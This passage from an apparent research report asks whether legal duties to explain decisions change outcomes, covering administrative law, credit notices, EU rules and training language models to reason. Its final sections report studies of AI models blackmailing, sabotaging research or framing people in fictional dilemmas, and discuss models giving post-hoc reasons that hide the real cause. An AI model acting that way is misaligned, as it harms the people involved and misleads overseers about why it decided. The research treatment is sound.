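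Lawyers call an agency's reasons "post hoc rationalizations" if the agency gives them after it announces its decision. An official who decides in January, finds her reasons in February and publishes both in March has therefore met the rule. So would a model that decides in a hidden scratchpad and then fills in the form, even though the form is a post-hoc report. A lender would break the rule if it sent Velez a refusal without reasons and asked the model for them only when she complained.

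### What an adequate reason has to address

In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration dropped a rule that would have required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to rely on automatic belts that people could detach. The agency said it could not predict that the rule would lead more people to wear seatbelts.

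The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this explanation in *State Farm* (1983). If detachable belts didn't work, the agency could have required airbags, which it still considered effective, but its statement didn't discuss that option. Lawyers defending the decision suggested that airbags might not suit small cars or might annoy the public, but the Court disregarded those reasons because the agency had not given them.

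The opinion lists the usual ways an agency can fail: relying on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, or giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise. These tests compare the explanation with the law, the problem and the evidence, not with the official's actual motives. Under similar tests, a loan officer who refused Velez because of her accent, but cited her missed payments, would probably pass. An officer who cited the same payments in good faith, but ignored two years of punctual payments since then, might fail.

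After *State Farm*, the outcome did change. A later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice describes a revived rule that required automatic belts or airbags in the front seats of new cars. The ruling may not have been the only cause, but the agency would have found it hard to drop the rule again, because it would have had to explain what was wrong with airbags despite its own findings that they worked.

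### Looking behind the stated reason

Courts could also test whether the stated reason was the real one, but they seldom do. In a dispute over livestock dealers' fees in Kansas City, a trial court let the dealers' lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture. They asked how much of the enormous record he had studied and emphasized that he had ignored a memorandum favoring the dealers. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer. It compared him to a judge, who could not do the job properly if losing parties could demand an account of how each ruling was reached.

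The justices later recognized an exception for strong evidence of bad faith or improper behavior, and that exception was decisive in a case about the 2020 census. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

After opponents sued, Ross filed a second memo disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time and that his own department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The government then had to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record. They showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and gave no sign that he was interested in voting rights. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but saw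 it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the office that runs the immigration courts, without success. Eventually Ross himself contacted the Attorney General. The Justice Department then sent a request that drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff, and declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

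In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the majority found that Ross had reasonably weighed the evidence and explained his decision, which would have passed the *State Farm* test. The Court sent the decision back anyway, because the only reason he gave "seems to have been contrived".

This test is still much weaker than the one used on language models in the hint experiments. The majority accepted that officials arrive with preferences, ask their staff to find legal support for those preferences, and have political motives they don't mention. Ross lost because the voting-rights reason seemed to have almost nothing to do with his decision. An officer who refused Velez partly for her debts and partly for her accent, and wrote down only the debts, would give an inaccurate account, but probably not a contrived one in the Court's sense.

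Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, objected that the Court had for the first time struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an adequate reason was sincere. Thomas warned that opponents of any policy could now claim the stated reason was a pretext and demand documents. The majority agreed that courts should rarely examine such an extensive record. Without those 12,000 pages, the Court would probably have accepted Ross's explanation.

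### What happened to the census question

The Court left Ross free to propose the question again with a better reason, as the Securities and Exchange Commission had done, but the ruling came on June 27, 2019, and the Census Bureau was due to start printing the forms in early July. Route Fifty's *Trump Opts for Federal Records Analysis Over Citizenship Question on 2020 Census* (2019) describes how little time this left for a new justification. The Bureau began printing forms without the question, while President Trump kept pushing for it in public.

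On July 11 Trump gave up on the census question and ordered federal agencies to hand over their citizenship records instead. SCOTUSblog's *Trump administration ends effort to include citizenship question on 2020 census* reports that Trump said a better explanation would have led to more litigation and considerable delay. *Trump announces end of fight to add citizenship question to census* reports that Attorney General William Barr insisted a new decision would have survived review but conceded that there was no time to litigate one.

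Testing Ross's reasons therefore changed the result, but mostly because of the printing deadline. The Securities and Exchange Commission had taken two years to write its second order, and the government may now have that much time. Anderson (2026) writes in *The 2030 Census is in Trouble* that Trump wants a citizenship question on the next census, which is planned for April 2030. If the administration has learned from 2019, it will settle on a defensible reason early and write fewer memos about looking for one.

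### The European duty

European Union law separates the same issues more explicitly. The EU's treaties require its institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to reasons from the administration. The Court of Justice treats missing or unclear reasons as a procedural fault, whether or not the decision was right. An institution normally has to give its reasons with the decision and can't supply them for the first time in court.

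Someone who thinks the stated purpose was false has to allege a "misuse of powers" instead. That requires objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the institution was mainly pursuing another purpose. As in the United States, it is far easier to show that reasons are inadequate than to show that they are insincere.

### Why testing adequacy can still matter

Even if courts seldom look for true motives, producing a reason they will accept can take a lot of work. Officials have to gather the evidence and address the obvious alternatives before anyone sues. Ross's staff spent months looking for another department willing to ask for citizenship data. The contracting officers in Stiglitz's study often seem to have held a competition instead of writing a justification. Officials less determined than Ross may drop a project while still trying to justify it, so it never reaches a court.

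This effect depends on what officials expect from a reviewer. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability, meaning the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone else. They concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only if they learn that they will face an audience before they form an opinion, don't know what the audience thinks, and expect it to care more about how they decide than about the result. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

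People who know what their audience wants tend to give it that. If Velez's loan officer knows that her manager dislikes risk, she can refuse the loan without much thought, but she has to prepare for objections from either side when she doesn't know his or her views. People who have already committed themselves can also avoid that work by looking for arguments in favor of what they have done.

Tetlock showed in a 1983 experiment that it matters when people learn they will have to justify a judgment. People read evidence from a murder case, and those who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. The effect disappeared if Tetlock told people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, but remained if he told them afterwards. Writing could have helped both groups defend their verdicts, but only the early warning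 changed how people took in the evidence.

Agencies meet some of these conditions. They know about judicial review before they start, and under *State Farm*, courts examine how they reached their decision. But agencies can guess which judges will hear the case, and they often know those judges' views.

Later research has complicated the advice about process. In 2017 Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,000 participants. Accountable forecasters did better than unaccountable ones. Those accountable for getting the answer right did better than those accountable for sound reasoning, by a margin that grew over time. Forecasters get enough results to learn from them. A lender learns much less from its results, so it has more reason to review the officer's process.

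### Judges and an audience of students

Liu's experiment on publicity tested accountability on 54 Chinese judges. They considered a case in which a man drowned after jumping into a swollen river to save a boy. His father claimed on the man's accident insurance, but the policy excluded dangers the insured had brought on himself. Liu expected judges who were thinking carefully to follow the contract despite their sympathy for the father.

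Some judges read that law students at Peking University would discuss the judges' decisions and reasoning without knowing who wrote them. In this group, 16 of 25 judges (64 percent) awarded full compensation, compared with 18 of 29 (62 percent) in the control group. The average award was about 62,000 yuan higher with the student audience, the opposite of what Liu predicted, but the standard error was twice the difference. The experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

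Liu suspects that the treatment was too weak, since the judges had only their collective pride as judges from Zhejiang at stake. (One table in the dissertation describes a stronger treatment that included national media coverage, but the materials the judges read mention only the students.) The notice about the students may also have come too late. The judges read it after the facts and both sides' arguments, just before choosing a verdict, when many of them may already have made up their minds. Tetlock's late warnings hadn't worked either. Both groups also had to write reasons on the next page, so Liu tested the effect of an audience, not of writing.

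The result is most relevant to a lender that tells its officers, in a note at the bottom of the form, that someone may look at a sample of anonymous forms. Such a note probably won't change many decisions.

### Stock phrases and rulings without reasons

Courts and agencies with too many cases spend less time giving reasons. Stiglitz mentions that the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit sometimes upholds an agency's action with a one-word opinion. Trial judges rarely explain rulings on evidence, and Stiglitz suggests that the burden of explaining such decisions may outweigh the benefit.

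Regulations issued in 2002 widened the power of the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, to uphold an immigration judge's decision without an opinion. They prescribed the sentences the Board had to use and forbade any further explanation. A decision in this form approves only the result, so the reader can't tell whether the Board agreed with the judge's reasoning.

In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Posner reported that over a year, one federal appeals court had reversed the Board, at least in part, in 40 percent of the 136 cases it decided on the merits, compared with 18 percent of the 82 other civil cases in which the government was defending a judgment. These numbers suggest that many poor decisions were getting through a process that no longer required the Board to write much. They don't show that leaving out reasons caused mistakes, because they include decisions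 that the Board did explain, and the people who appeal are not a random sample.

A stock phrase can explain almost nothing, and courts have refused to accept such phrases as reasons. When the highway agency defended its decision on seatbelts by citing "substantial uncertainty", the Supreme Court replied that reciting those words was not enough and that the agency had to explain the evidence it had and how that evidence led to its choice. The European Court of Human Rights has found violations in many cases where judges kept people in jail before trial by repeating formulas such as "the nature of the offence" without discussing the particular prisoner.

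Neither kind of test works on such stock phrases. A court can't check the phrase against the evidence, because it would fit almost any file. It also doesn't show what caused the decision. If a lender writes "excessive obligations" on every refusal, Velez can't tell from those words why it refused her.

### Officials who let a model write

Officials can use language models to write specific reasons for every case with little effort, and some have tried. In 2023 a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child had to pay fees for therapy, and included the answers in a ruling in the child's favor. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and found that Padilla had not handed the decision over to a machine, because he had reached and justified it before using ChatGPT.

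The model came in late, which is reassuring for a court worried about who decides. But it also means that the model's text could not have improved the decision, as some people hope writing does. Liu's finding that delegated writing reinforces judges' biases points to the same problem, although the judges in that study delegated to people.

In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They told Senator Charles Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for one and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other, and that both drafts had gone out without the usual checks. That November another federal judge, Sara Ellis, described body-camera video in which an immigration agent in Chicago gave ChatGPT a short description and some pictures and had it write an account for a use-of-force report. Ellis wrote that this undermined the credibility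 of such reports and might explain why they didn't match video of the events.

People noticed these problems because the texts contained mistakes that a reader could check. A well-made text would be harder to challenge. *Chenery* does not require officials to write the text themselves, as long as they adopt its reasons when they decide. *Morgan* would usually prevent a lawyer from asking how carefully the officials had read the draft. A text that fits the evidence and covers the important points would probably satisfy the *State Farm* test, whoever or whatever wrote it.

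That weakens the main way testing adequacy changes decisions. An official can have a model draft a case for granting a license and another for refusing it, and sign the one she prefers. She still can't create evidence or get another department to cooperate, so the effect would be smallest in large decisions like the one about the census and greatest in routine ones, where the file usually contains something to support either result and nobody has time to look closely.

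Specific detail also becomes weaker evidence that an officer considered the case. A letter that discussed Velez's five months in her job and her two missed payments used to show that somebody had at least opened her file. A model can now produce that letter after an officer has typed only "refuse". The prompt may then be better evidence than the letter of how the decision was made. A timestamped prompt asking for reasons to refuse Velez would show that the decision came before the reasons, much as Ross's internal documents did.

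## Do explanation laws change automated decisions or only the explanations?

Some laws make companies explain decisions that software makes with little or no human involvement, and a few come close to prescribing a fixed format. A US lender that refuses an applicant a loan can take its reasons from a federal sample form. A social media platform that removes a post in the European Union must report its reasons to a public database with fixed fields. If sceptics are right, such laws produce more explanations without changing who gets a loan or which posts are removed.

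### Reason codes from a credit score

Suppose the lender gives Velez points for six factors and approves anyone who scores at least 200. She scores 165. Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, obliges the lender to tell her the principal reasons. The lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed, but the CFPB also accepts the average for all applicants, or any method that gives substantially similar results. With invented scores, the two comparisons might look like this:

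| Factor | Velez | Average of narrow passes | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 35 | +5 | 48 | −8 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 26 | −16 | 30 | −20 |
| Debts relative to income | 22 | 34 | −12 | 36 | −14 |
| Payment history | 30 | 44 | −14 | 52 | −22 |
| Length of credit history | 38 | 36 | +2 | 45 | −7 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 25 | 28 | −3 | 31 | −6 |
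| Total | 165 | 203 | −38 | 242 | −77 |

Each factor has a reason code, and the software prints the codes for the factors with the largest gaps. If the lender gives four reasons and compares Velez with applicants who narrowly got a loan, it will list her length of employment, payment history, debts and recent inquiries. If it compares her with all applicants, payment history moves to the top and income replaces inquiries. Both notices are lawful. The second could lead her to look for a better-paid job, although she already scores higher on income than the average applicant who narrowly got a loan.

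The reasons come after the score, so they can't affect it, and the lender doesn't have to send them with the refusal. One of the CFPB's sample letters gives no reasons and tells the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender has 30 days from her request to provide them. The Supreme Court doesn't let federal agencies wait that long to give reasons for their decisions.

The notice can also give a reason as brief as "length of employment," so Velez may never learn that five months was too short or that she missed the pass mark by 35 points. The CFPB is stricter about which factors the lender must name. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, and it must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the link to repayment isn't obvious. Nor can it simply pass on the key factors behind a credit bureau's score. If her score falls in a range that neither approves nor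 rejects her and an officer then refuses the loan, the notice must include reasons from both the score and the officer's review.

### Which US rules still stand

The CFPB once told lenders that they had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complicated for them to identify any (*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, 2022). A later circular, first released in September 2023, added that a lender using AI could not rely on the sample checklist when the listed reasons were not the real ones (CFPB, 2024).

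The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the rule they interpreted remains in force, and its official commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender used, with no exception for complex models. The CFPB also did not withdraw the appendix that contains the sample forms and the warning against ticking the nearest reason on the list. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, still carried that appendix in August 2026.

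By then the CFPB had changed other parts of Regulation B. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes that took effect on July 21, 2026. The rule no longer recognizes disparate impact, the idea that a neutral policy can be unlawful because it hurts one group more than others. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the reasons in a refusal notice.

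The end of disparate impact could still make the reasons less useful. An applicant whose notice cited "length of residence" might once have argued under Regulation B that this factor excludes members of her ethnic group more often without good cause. Now she would need evidence that the lender treated her differently because of her ethnicity, and an accurate list of reasons might contain no sign of that. The change may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group filed a lawsuit against it on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

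NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, an advocacy group, has criticized the federal bank regulator's AI framework for ignoring algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons. Colorado will soon require more than a list of factors. From January 1, 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). That could change individual decisions. For example, if the bank's file said Velez had been in her job for five weeks instead of five months, she could spot the error and ask for a new score. If the bank gave only "length of employment" as the reason, it would look right to her.

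### Has the duty changed who gets credit?

Regulation B might change the model a lender uses, though it can't change a score the software has already calculated. A lender may stop using the age of an applicant's car if it would be embarrassed to give that as a reason for refusal. Another may keep a simple scorecard because it can't get clear reasons out of a neural network.

The market for credit-scoring models designed to provide reason codes suggests that the duty to give reasons influences what lenders buy. In 2018 Equifax, a US credit bureau, announced a neural network for credit scoring that it had constrained so that lenders could get reason codes from it. A typical constraint is that a higher income can never lower the score, so no applicant is told that she earns too much.

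Lenders' use of constrained networks doesn't show that anybody received a different decision, because a constrained network might approve almost exactly the same people as an unconstrained one. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to run the same applications through the model a lender uses and the one it would have chosen without Regulation B. The CFPB's commentary and guidance contain no such comparison, and nothing here resembles Stiglitz's evidence on federal contracts. The claim that reason codes have improved lending is plausible but has no direct evidence.

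### A database of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act prescribes the form of an explanation in more detail. Under Article 17, an online service that removes or hides a user's post, suspends an account or cuts off payments must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, identify the law or term of service that the user broke, and explain why the content broke it. It must also disclose whether software found the content or helped make the decision.

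All but the smallest platforms must send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Platforms complete much of the statement by choosing from menus, which cover the type of restriction, the type of violation, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. They explain the facts in a text field.

Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), analyzed all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. That is about 40 a second, so software must have filled in nearly all of them. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all for X. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, which did not always suit what they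 had to report.

Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), examined 131 million statements from November 2023. They concluded that the database had made moderation somewhat more transparent but its fields left platforms a lot of discretion over what to disclose. Platforms also cite their own terms of service far more often than the law. This means a platform can write both the rule and the explanation of how a user broke it, whereas a lender takes its sample reasons from a regulator.

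These studies can show whether the records are consistent, but not whether the duty changed what platforms remove. The database has no entries from before the duty began, and none for posts that platforms considered and left up. The records could look the same whether moderators became more careful or the same software removed the same posts and then filled in a form. A better test would compare how a platform treats similar posts inside and outside the EU, before and after the law took effect. Without such a test, there is no good evidence that the law changed platforms' decisions, although there is good evidence that it produced hundreds of millions of explanations.

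### A right to an explanation in Europe

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation but doesn't set a fixed format for it. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can fully automate a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person affected explicitly consents. That person can contest the decision, give her side and ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 15, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

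Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of their own case. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that it gave no such general right, and that the Court of Justice would have to settle how much explanation the law required.

The Court did so in February 2025. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the company had assessed her, and the Court held that she was entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in terms she could understand and use to challenge the result. Providing the algorithm or a description of every computational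 step would not be enough. If a company claims that the answer is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The Court also suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell Velez that with two years in her job (30 points instead of 10) and debts of 35 percent of her income (37 points instead of 22), she would have scored exactly 200 and got the loan. That is more useful than the reason "length of employment" because it gives her specific figures to aim for.

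A ruling about an explanation need not change the decision. The Court decided what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell CK, not whether the operator should have given her a contract. An earlier judgment, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, is more likely to have affected decisions. The Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A lender could respond by having its officers reconsider low scores, which might change some results, or by having them confirm every low score without reviewing it.

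The recent research that SmarterArticles reviews is about the quality of explanations and doesn't address whether lenders have changed their decisions or only the explanations they give. A legal scholar in Poland, for example, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and researchers in Germany argue that people can't use the most popular methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong.

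A revised EU directive on consumer credit gives applicants stronger rights. If automated processing played any part in assessing Velez, she could ask for a clear explanation, human intervention, and a review of the decision. A review can turn a refusal into a loan, which an explanation alone can't do. But the provisions have applied only since November 20, 2026, so it is too early for anyone to have measured how often reviews do this.

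### When does Article 86 apply?

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that, unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this one also covers decisions in which a human took part. An officer who refused Velez after reading a model's recommendation would have to explain what part the recommendation played in the refusal.

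The guide, written before lawmakers amended the Act, gives a starting date of August 2, 2026. That is still the general date of application, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for systems like credit scoring now apply from December 2, 2027.

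Article 86 seems to have kept the earlier date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But section 1 of Chapter III contains the test for which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until that test applies. The right has probably existed since August 2026, but a court may have to decide. Either way, there has been no time to find out whether it changes decisions.

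### Choosing among explanations

A company that has to explain a refusal may pick the explanation that suits it best. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank facing an applicant it has turned down. The applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal, so the bank wants one that is hard to attack. This is a problem only if the bank has several plausible explanations to choose from, and most of the paper's experiments test whether it does.

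In one example from Bordt and colleagues, four programs explained the same prediction by an income model about one person. SHAP, which compares a person with a reference group, found that the first of 12 factors mattered a lot. DiCE, which looks for changes that would reverse the decision, gave the most weight to the ninth. Bordt and colleagues also counted the counterfactual explanations, the kind DiCE gives, for each borrower in a standard German credit dataset with 20 facts per person. With a common type of complex model, every borrower had more than 100.

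The company also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. On breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues compared a classifier with 96 percent accuracy to the same classifier trained on random labels, and the SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. An auditor who saw only those explanations might not notice that the second model had learned nothing about cancer.

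Some of this disagreement is harmless because the programs compute answers to different questions. Bordt and colleagues accept this but argue that a bank can then choose which question to answer. They show with an artificial example that changing only the reference group can move nearly all the weight from one factor to another. The two notices for Velez show a milder version of this effect, with three of the four reasons staying the same because her scorecard is so simple.

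Having many explanations to choose from also doesn't let a bank make one up, because anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual. They could test whether Velez would have got the loan with two years in her job and lower debts. But the bank can still choose a true explanation that leaves out an important factor. Suppose its model uses postal codes, and a different postal code would also have reversed her refusal. With 100 accurate explanations available, the bank can easily give her one that doesn't mention the postal code. Regulation B forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, which works well for a scorecard, where the points show what each factor contributed. With a complex model, whether the postal code is a principal reason may depend on the program that ranks the factors.

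The argument also suggests how these laws could change decisions for the worse. A lender might have two equally accurate models that disagree on six of every 100 applicants. If it picks the one whose explanations are harder to contest, those six people get a different decision for a reason unrelated to their finances. Whether lenders do this is unknown, since Bordt and colleagues experimented on public datasets and did not study any company's behavior.

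They advise an outside examiner to ignore the explanations and test the model. To check whether an explanation matches the model, the examiner must be able to submit made-up applications and see the results. An examiner with that access can compare refusal rates for different groups directly. This advice is convincing for a regulator, but Velez has no such access. A selective explanation may still help her correct an error or improve her next application, if it is true.

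Bordt and colleagues also expect simple models to leave less room for manipulation, though they knew of no research that had tested this when the parties have opposed interests. If they are right, a law that steered lenders toward scorecards might do more good by doing so than through the notices it required.

### Can reasons restrain a machine?

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that lawmakers have taken a tool designed for people and applied it to algorithms. In their account, the law requires reasons in order to improve decisions, help people contest them, respect human autonomy and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Having to give reasons improves a person's decisions because she slows down, worries about colleagues and critics, and feels bound by the reasons she gave before. An algorithm does none of this, and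 it has usually made its prediction before another program produces the explanation, which the algorithm doesn't use.

They find that automated explanations also do little to help people contest decisions. The output of a tool like SHAP is at best a clue for a specialist, and most applicants couldn't read the charts. They worry that such explanations can nonetheless be very effective at strengthening authority. They cite research in which people complied more readily when a computer gave them a justification with no real content, and a report that GPT-4 wrote coherent explanations for wrong answers. A right to an explanation might then hurt Velez by persuading her to accept a refusal she should have challenged.

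This describes the lender's scorecard accurately, and a well-written letter might make its result seem more considered than it was.

A language model that fills in its reasons before its decision can use those reasons to decide. Somov and colleagues found that editing the form sometimes changed the decision, and Liang and colleagues found that explaining first helped one model and hurt another. A requirement to write reasons can therefore change a model's decisions, for better or worse, even though the model has no reputation to protect.

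The part of the argument about social pressure is better supported. In Mehta's experiment, telling models that researchers were watching hardly changed what the models reported, and a model that assesses each application separately doesn't have to stay consistent with reasons it gave earlier. Any effect a reasons field has on a model therefore depends on where the field appears and what the model is asked to write in it.

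The laws leave this to the company. Regulation B allows a lender to supply reasons weeks after a refusal. Article 15 of the GDPR requires the company to answer only when someone asks. A platform must send its statement of reasons when it restricts a post, but its software can fill in the fields after deciding. So a lender could have a language model decide about Velez in hidden reasoning and a second program write the notice without breaking any of these rules, as long as the notice was accurate. To use the effect that Somov and colleagues measured, a law would have to require the model to write its reasons first and decide from them.

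Wasserman Rozen and colleagues concede that a duty to explain might influence the people around a model, such as its designers, but suspect that this influence is small. They offer no evidence that it is small, and influencing these people may be the most promising way for the duty to change decisions. The employee who chooses a scorecard's factors has a reputation to protect and a manager to answer to, and she knows that each factor may appear in thousands of refusal letters. She can slow down, reconsider and drop "age of automobile" because she wouldn't want to defend it. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to study the factors that lenders considered and rejected, which never appear in a notice to someone like Velez.

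## Does training on explanations change how a model decides?

A lender that wants a model's reasons to shape its decisions can also change the model. Developers do this mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce a set of example texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

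The effect of training on explanations depends on what the training rewards. A developer can reward a valid form, good reasons, a decision that follows from the reasons, or an honest account written after the decision. Suppose the model refuses Maria Velez because of her clumsy English, then fills in a valid form that cites her debts. The form would earn a reward for valid JSON but not for honesty.

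### Rewarding a valid form

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a small model to turn loosely written records into JSON. They compared each output with a correct version:

reward = ½ × (matching fields / all fields + shorter length / longer length)

With four reasons, four pieces of evidence and a decision, the loan form has nine fields. The decision counts for no more than any other field, so a form that gets only the decision wrong would match on eight of the nine. It would also have almost the right length, so it would score about 0.94. Another reward, of 1 or 0, depends only on whether the reasoning and the answer appear in correctly marked sections.

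Agarwal and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model on examples of reasoning written by another model. That model had seen both the original text and the completed form, and had been told to explain how one led to the other. The small model was therefore learning to reason from post-hoc reports.

A larger study tested whether training on format affects reasoning. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, trained two Llama models on about 37,000 schemas. A program scored each output by the share of its tokens that were correct, so an almost valid form still earned something. These are the percentages of correct outputs before and after the reinforcement learning:

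| Test | Llama 3.1 8B before | After | Llama 3.2 3B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in difficult schemas | 36.5 | 79.7 | 28.5 | 72.5 |
| Grade-school math | 95.9 | 90.9 | 81.0 | 84.2 |
| Competition math | 85.6 | 88.0 | 35.4 | 43.2 |
| General knowledge | 71.8 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 58.0 |
| Science questions | 85.0 | 84.8 | 79.3 | 78.2 |

The models became much better at following schemas, but five of their eight reasoning scores fell and three rose. All the reasoning tests required JSON, so a model could score higher just by making fewer formatting errors. The larger model's competition math score is hard to believe, since GPT-4o got only 41.4 percent on the same test.

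Lu and colleagues had the smaller model write comments inside the form, explaining its choices before each field. The checking program ignored these comments. In a short training run, this raised the model's schema score from 31 to 45 percent, but its competition math score fell from 39 to 37 percent. The comments seem to have helped the model fill in the form without making it better at math.

Much of this training asked the model to invent contents that fit a schema, with no file that the contents had to match. A lender would want to know whether that makes a model more likely to invent evidence. One of Lu and colleagues' tests comes close to measuring this, because it included requests where none of the available software functions was relevant, so the model should not have called any. After training, the smaller model's score on these requests fell from 73 to 45 percent, while the larger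 model's rose from 60 to 66 percent. However, the smaller model had rarely produced a valid call before training, so many of its earlier correct answers may have been accidental.

### Teaching a model to give good reasons

In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a way to teach a model to reason from written rules. The model first receives a request and the relevant safety rules, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the rules, selects the best examples. The developers remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scores the answers. OpenAI reported that models trained this way resisted more attempts to trick them into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless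 requests.

The judge in the final stage doesn't see the reasoning. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can change the reasoning it writes without changing what it does.

Deliberative alignment changes the reasons and the answers together, so we can't tell from its results how much the reasons contribute. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, the model took the unethical option 22 percent of the time.

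They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an AI facing similar dilemmas and doing the right thing. To get better reasons in the examples, they generated the responses with instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training. In another version, the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Unethical actions (%) |
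|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Right action | 30 million | 15 |
| Right action with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3 |
| Right action with ethical reasoning, more examples | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users, with ethical reasoning | 3 million | 1 |

The AI did the right thing in every example about its own dilemmas, so the drop from 15 to 3 percent must come from something else in the text. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the reasons given. Hidden reasoning was off, so "reasoning" here means the explanation the user sees. That makes the result more relevant to a form.

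The quality of the reasons mattered too. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why. A model trained on the first drafts took the unethical option 19 percent of the time, barely less than without the training. Before training, models that chose blackmail often also gave reasons. One called it "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because its main goal was at stake. A lender might therefore gain little from fine-tuning a model on its officers' old forms, which give "excessive obligations" as the reason for every refusal.

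The model trained on the advice examples also did better in a broader audit for misbehavior than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Neither test involved ordinary close decisions like Velez's, so the size of the effect on lending is unknown.

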